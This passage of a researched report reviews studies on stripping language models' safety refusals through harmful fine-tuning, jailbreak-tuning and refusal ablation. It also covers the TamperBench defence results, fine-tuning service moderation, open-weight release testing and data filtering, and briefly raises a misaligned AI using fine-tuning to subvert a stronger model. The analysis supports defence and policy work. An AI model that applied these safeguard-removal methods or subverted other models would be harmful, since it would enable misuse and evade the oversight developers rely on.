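| 70 billion (Llama 3.3) | 82% | 18% | 78% | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| 405 billion | 85% | 3% | 80% | 0.03 | 0.68 |

The smallest and largest models look about equally safe with safeguards in place, but the largest scores twice as high as the smallest once fine-tuning removes them. A developer who tests only the intact model would miss nearly all of this difference. Fine-tuning barely changed accuracy at any size, so the models already had the knowledge.

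Greater knowledge explains only part of the increase, since compliance after fine-tuning also rose with model size. The larger models also lost less of their general quality. On harmless trivia questions, fine-tuning cut the 1-billion-parameter model's rating from 80 to 58 percent, while the 405-billion-parameter model's rating fell only from 97 to 92 percent.

The method of removing safeguards also mattered. The team tried refusal ablation, which edits the weights to suppress the refusal direction and needs no training. The ablated 8-billion-parameter Llama reached 98 percent compliance and a product of about 0.73, higher than the fine-tuned 405-billion-parameter model's. The team could not produce a good ablated version of the largest model for comparison.

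Qwen 2.5 models showed a similar pattern up to 32 billion parameters. After harmful fine-tuning, the product for biological weapons rose from about 0.23 at half a billion parameters to 0.78 at 32 billion, and was 0.77 at 72 billion.

The product is a rough measure. The questions have four options, so a model that answered every question at random would still score about 0.25. The product also overstates the danger if a model is worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones on the same subject, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge. Still, the claim that larger models are more dangerous without safeguards has the firmest basis of the three, because it requires only that larger models have more knowledge and that removing the safeguards leaves it intact.

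### TamperBench and the ceiling on the score

The broadest comparison of attacks on open-weight models is TamperBench, in which Hossain and colleagues applied nine attacks to 21 models of up to 8 billion parameters. For nearly every combination of model and attack, they searched 40 training runs for the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general ability test by no more than a tenth. Three of the eleven authors work at FAR.AI, and two of those co-wrote the main jailbreak-tuning paper, so this is not a fully independent check.

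All 21 models scored above 0.74 for harmfulness under at least one attack. Jailbreak-tuning with a competing-objectives jailbreak was the most harmful attack on 14 of them. It averaged 0.84, only slightly above ordinary harmful fine-tuning, which averaged 0.82 when it trained all the weights and 0.81 when it trained only a small set of added weights. Jailbreak-tuning averaged less than ordinary harmful fine-tuning when it used a cue (0.79) or a style instruction (0.76).

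Different test conditions explain some of the apparent conflict between these results and the 2025 experiments. Murphy and colleagues had found that jailbreak-tuning has an advantage mainly when harmful data or training is limited. TamperBench removed those limits to match what an attacker can do with open weights. Adding a jailbreak makes little difference to an attacker with that much freedom, but it matters more to one who has to get past a provider's moderation.

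Hossain and colleagues also ran what they call preliminary experiments on two larger models:

| Attack | Larger model | Score | 8-billion-parameter model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning | Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | Qwen3-8B | 0.89 |
| Ordinary harmful fine-tuning | Qwen3-32B | 0.86 | Qwen3-8B | 0.81 |
| Ordinary harmful fine-tuning | Llama-3-70B | 0.93 | Llama-3-8B | 0.83 |

Model size seems to make no difference under jailbreak-tuning, but the final harmfulness scores may be too close to the maximum of 1 to show one. A model that averages 0.89 is already giving nearly complete answers to nearly every request. If the larger model lost its refusals after a tenth of the training, its final score would look the same.

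Ordinary harmful fine-tuning left scores slightly further below the maximum, and the larger models scored higher by 0.05 and 0.10. These gaps are in the direction that Bowen and colleagues would predict, but they are weak evidence. The larger models had fewer training runs to search through, and their harmful examples came from a different dataset than in the main experiments. It is unclear from the paper which dataset was used for the 8-billion-parameter scores. A fairer test of size would use so little harmful data that no model came near the maximum, and would measure refusals separately from answer quality.

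### Defences built into the weights

TamperBench's 21 models included five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other teams had trained to keep refusing after fine-tuning and then released. Most held up no better than the original. One, CRL, pushes the model's internal states for harmful requests away from those for harmless ones. It reduced the damage from harmless fine-tuning, lowering the average score from 0.35 to 0.26, but made no difference to the average under deliberate attack.

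TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and rewards safeguards that survive them, did better. Under the most effective attack, the TAR model scored about 0.76, against 0.88 for the undefended model. Across the harmful attacks, it still refused 38 percent of requests, compared with 10 percent for the undefended model, so its lower score reflected more refusals as well as any decline in answer quality.

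That partial success came with a loss of ability so large that few developers would release the model. Before any attack, the TAR model scored only 18 percent on the general test of ability, compared with about 45 percent for the original and about 10 percent for guessing. Part of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, but when Hossain and colleagues had another model grade the answers regardless of format, the score rose only to 24 percent.

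The team itself then applied seven defences to each of three 8-billion-parameter models, producing a separate set of 21 defended models. None resisted the full range of attacks while keeping its abilities. Four of the defences left the average score under harmful attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others almost destroyed the Llama models' general ability, yet attackers could still raise those models' scores to 0.70 or more. TAR lowered the average on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79 but did not lower it on the other two models.

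Some of these defences may have failed because of how they were implemented rather than because the ideas behind them were wrong. The team used the settings from each defence's original paper, and one defence, RSN-Tune, showed no benefit even with its inventors' code. Results improved when the researchers tuned two of the defences against a weakened attack. The better of the two was Booster, which trains a model so that a step of harmful fine-tuning does less damage. On Qwen3-8B, it cut the score after the weakened attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, every version still ended at 0.82 or higher.

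A defence can therefore look strong if its developers test it only against a weak attack. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that defence papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful training, but that in tests by other teams the best defences withstood only several hundred. All the defences in TamperBench try to preserve refusals. The study did not test removing dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it.

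## Consequences for fine-tuning services and open-weight releases

Murphy and colleagues conclude that anyone who releases a fine-tunable model also releases its "evil twin", an equally capable model that will comply with any request. They argue that fine-tuning removes safeguards cheaply, that the model keeps its abilities, and that no known safeguard withstands deliberate tampering. If all three premises hold, developers should base release decisions on what the model could do if it never refused, and ignore how reliably it refuses.

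Murphy and colleagues therefore recommend that developers test extensively what harm a fine-tunable model is capable of before releasing it. Developers should also prepare a formal assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that nobody could use the model to cause severe harm even if every safeguard failed. Murphy and colleagues consider such a failure likely.

### How well the premises hold

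The best-supported finding is that removing safeguards takes little data and time. As few as ten harmful examples stripped small open models of nearly all their refusals, and Murphy and colleagues removed GPT-4.1's safeguards in less than an hour, including ten minutes of engineering time. Companies have since replaced most of the models in these experiments, but Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that Anthropic tested a recent open-weight model in September 2026. Once its safety restrictions were removed, the model complied with every harmful request in one set of tests.

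The measurements do not establish that the twin is "equally capable". General knowledge mostly survived fine-tuning, especially in larger models, but some altered models lost much of their ability to reason, and nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct. The claim can also understate the danger, because someone who holds the weights can train a model to be better at a harmful task as well as more willing to do it. Equal ability is still a sensible assumption for planning a release.

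The TamperBench results support the premise about tampering for defences that try to preserve refusals. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data does not stop anyone from removing the refusals, but it leaves the altered model with less dangerous knowledge. This is compatible with the evil-twin argument, because the twin still exists but has no more of that knowledge than the original. A developer could cite such filtering in the kind of assurance case that Murphy and colleagues ask for.

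### Why a service differs from a release

Murphy and colleagues apply the argument to both fine-tuning services and open-weight models. Stanford HAI made a similar but slightly weaker claim in January 2024, describing closed models with a fine-tuning service as "much closer" to open ones in risk.

The argument is weaker for fine-tuning services than for open-weight releases. A customer who jailbreak-tunes a model through a service gets access to one altered model, which the provider can monitor and shut off, whereas an altered open-weight model can spread to any number of people.

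How useful the provider's powers are depends on how well it uses them, and there is little public evidence about that. Murphy and colleagues showed that harmful training could get past moderation and that the resulting models answered harmful test requests, but they did not measure how long a provider would take to notice a customer who kept making such requests. Monitoring has one advantage over testing the finished model, because the customer has to use the cue to get harmful answers and those exchanges pass through the provider's systems. A tester who does not know the cue may see mostly refusals.

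Murphy and colleagues point out that providers are still at a disadvantage, because an attacker needs only one attack that moderation fails to block. They suggest stricter moderation for models that learn harmful behaviour more easily, so Gemini 2.0 Flash would get stricter screening than its predecessor. They also raise the possibility that a misaligned AI system of limited ability could use a fine-tuning service to subvert a much more capable model.

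A provider can therefore reasonably give its safeguards some weight when deciding whether to offer fine-tuning. But it would need to show that they work against people trying to defeat them, and estimate how much harm a customer could do before anyone noticed.

### What the services offer and check

OpenAI, whose models appear most often in the jailbreak-tuning experiments, is ending self-serve fine-tuning. It notified developers on 7 May 2026 and closed the service that day to organisations that had never used it. On 2 July it closed the service to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers cannot start new fine-tuning jobs after 6 January 2027.

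Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions on 14 January 2027, eight days after the last training jobs. An earlier copy of OpenAI's *Deprecations* list gave 23 October 2026 as the end date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-4. These two dates cover all the OpenAI models that Murphy and colleagues jailbreak-tuned.

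OpenAI gave a commercial reason for winding down self-serve fine-tuning. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes an email in which the company told developers that its newer models are much better at following instructions and that prompting is now cheaper and faster, so "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning." The quoted passage does not mention safety, and nothing OpenAI has published on the wind-down credits research on jailbreak-tuning.

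For the customers who remain, OpenAI tests each finished model in 13 categories, including threats, instructions for self-harm, sexual content involving minors, and advice on committing illicit acts. Each category has a pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model from deployment if too many examples fail. These tests should catch a model that has become generally harmful. A model that complies with harmful requests only when the prompt contains a certain cue is harder to catch, as the backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo showed in 2023.

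Google still offers fine-tuning, now on much newer models than those in the 2025 experiments. The examples in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* use Gemini 3.5 Flash. Customers can have Google automatically evaluate the model after training, but this evaluation tests quality, and the guide's sample measures fluency. The steps for creating a tuning job include no safety test. Google may run checks that the guide does not describe, so the guide does not show whether the lack of moderation that Murphy and colleagues found in 2025 persists.

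Amazon offers fine-tuning for both closed and open-weight models. The list in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* includes Amazon's own Nova models, several versions of Llama, and Claude 3 Haiku, the only Anthropic model on it. In February 2026, Amazon announced that it had added open-weight models from OpenAI and Qwen to a second kind of fine-tuning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of giving it answers to copy.

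Moderating fine-tuning jobs achieves less when the model's weights are already public. If Amazon rejects a harmful training job for Llama, the customer can download Llama and run the job elsewhere. The rejection may still stop people who lack the hardware or skill to do the training themselves.

Thinking Machines specialises in fine-tuning for customers. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* presents its service, Tinker, as a stage between ordinary access to a model and the release of its weights. The company accepts that fine-tuning allows worse misuse than prompting does, but considers it less risky than a full release because a provider can monitor use, maintain guardrails and revoke access.

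This reasoning depends on the weights staying with the provider. Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use* refer to fine-tuned models that customers download for use in their own environment. After the download, the provider cannot monitor or withdraw the model, and the service becomes another way to obtain an altered open-weight model. The terms also make customers responsible for ensuring that they use their own training data lawfully.

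### The case for open weights, and for restraint

Open weights have benefits that a service cannot fully match. A hospital can run a model on its own machines without sending patients' records to an AI company. Start-ups, schools and governments can adapt a model without depending on a supplier that might retire it, a problem OpenAI's fine-tuning customers now face. Thinking Machines adds that without strong open models, the skill of training them could become concentrated in a few companies.

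Open weights also make independent research possible, including research on this subject. Qi, Panda and colleagues could follow Llama-2's predictions token by token because Meta had published the weights, and TamperBench tested every defence on open models. Fine-tuning also helps people protect computer systems. Thinking Machines notes that the winning team in a US government competition on AI and cybersecurity fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws.

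The main argument for restraint is that developers cannot recall released weights. If a model proves more dangerous than expected, its developer can only warn people. Attackers may also benefit sooner than defenders, because even if both use the model to find the same flaw, defenders still have to repair every affected system. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, who support open models in principle, add in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that a single major misuse could turn the public against openness.

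Much of the dispute over open-weight releases is about how much one more release adds to the existing risk. If criminals can already download a model that is just as useful to them, withholding another protects few people and denies everyone its benefits. Developers have begun to test how much a model would add to the risk before they release it.

### Testing the worst case

OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety tests and released it that August. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes the most important of these tests, in which OpenAI researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as they feared an attacker would. This is a harsher test than only removing refusals, because it also tries to raise the model's ability.

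The altered gpt-oss performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" level of dangerous capability in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what was possible in biology, but not substantially. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

OpenAI took an approach close to the one Murphy and colleagues recommend. It assumed that the safeguards would fail and assessed what the model could do without them. But it used two standards that can lead to different conclusions. The "High" level is a fixed threshold that OpenAI set itself, while the comparison with other open models changes whenever someone releases a better one.

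Özcan and colleagues object to that moving baseline and to companies setting their own tests without outside oversight. Small increases in danger can compound. If ten releases in a row each made open models 5 percent more dangerous than the best one before, the tenth would leave the danger about 63 percent above where it began (1.05 to the tenth power is 1.63). A developer can also make its own test easier to pass by waiting for a less careful competitor to release a model first. Özcan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss and published no comparable tests.

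Thinking Machines followed a similar procedure in 2026 for its open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company states that refusals are not a durable safeguard for open weights. It therefore fine-tuned versions that comply with harmful requests and tested their capabilities in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These capabilities were comparable to those of existing open-weight models.

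Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release, with FAR.AI covering those same weapons and cyberattacks. This testing partly addresses the complaint about oversight, although the company still chose the testers and made the decision. It does not address the complaint about the baseline, because the company again concluded that the models added little to the risk from models already available. Thinking Machines acknowledges that it has not yet decided what evidence should justify each step towards release.

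An assurance case of the kind Murphy and colleagues want would have to meet the stricter standard of showing that the model cannot cause severe harm at all, regardless of what else is on the internet. That may be easy for a weak model, but the developer of a strong one would have to show that it lacks particular dangerous abilities, which depend partly on the choice of training data.

### Removing the knowledge instead of guarding it

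Researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after filtering out text related to biological threats. The filtered models did much worse on proxy questions for dangerous biological knowledge, and the team found no loss of unrelated abilities.

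The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on text about biological threats. The models still showed substantial resistance after as many as 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens, which the team estimated was more than ten times the resistance that earlier defences had achieved. Jailbreak-tuning can make a model reveal information it has already learned using only a few harmful examples, but an attacker who wants to restore missing knowledge has to collect the material and train the model on it.

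However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt. A model connected to a search tool might therefore find and use information its developer had filtered out. The models were also small by current standards. Thinking Machines considers filtering promising but unproven, and warns that a model with strong general reasoning might infer the missing knowledge.

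Filtering might also work less well for hacking than for biology. Thinking Machines hopes filtering will work because much of biology rests on specific experimental findings, which a model has to learn from its training data. Hacking probably depends more on programming and reasoning, which a developer can hardly remove from a model it sells for those abilities. *Deep Ignorance* covered only biological threats, so it doesn't show how well filtering would work for hacking.

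### Altered models in circulation

People often remove the safeguards from open models. In July 2026, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed, Stokel-Walker reported that November in the news publication Transformer.

The figure counts tagged uploads, so it does not measure harm or the number of users. One original can have many altered versions, and a tag does not prove that the alteration worked. Some of these models may not have been made by jailbreak-tuning, since editing the weights to suppress the refusal direction is a popular alternative. Still, the count shows that many users do not need to fine-tune a model themselves, because someone has already posted an altered one.

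Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. The policy does not clearly cover models that simply lack safeguards, because they may not have been designed for any of these purposes. In early October the site removed one model whose creator had advertised it for cyberattacks. Others with similar descriptions stayed up, and the company did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why they were treated differently.

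The developer of one tool for removing safeguards said that the result is just "an answering machine", which people need not use for harm. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but distinguished this from unrestricted mass distribution. The two views are compatible. Taking down altered models would do little to stop a skilled attacker but might still slow a casual one.

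### Rules on modified models

Developers' licences formally cover altered models. Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), for example, applies to modified versions and forbids anyone to remove the model's protective measures to do something the policy prohibits. It seems to allow researchers to remove them to study the model. Removing them to commit a crime would breach the policy, but the company has no technical means of enforcing it on a downloaded copy.

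The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, comes closer to the advice of Murphy and colleagues. Its safety chapter, which covers only the most capable models, calls for safeguards that are robust to adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks. Companies must take into account how they release the model and should evaluate it with methods that match what malicious users could realistically achieve. For an open-weight model, this suggests tests like those on gpt-oss.

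The AI Act places fewer duties on a person who alters a model than on its original developer. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Jailbreak-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that. Other laws still apply to what the person does with the model, but the original developer is responsible for anticipating the alteration.

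In July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised that people inside and outside each company would test its systems for security risks before release. These tests could include fine-tuned versions of a model, but the commitments did not specifically require it. None of the seven companies was Chinese, although Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also release capable open-weight models.
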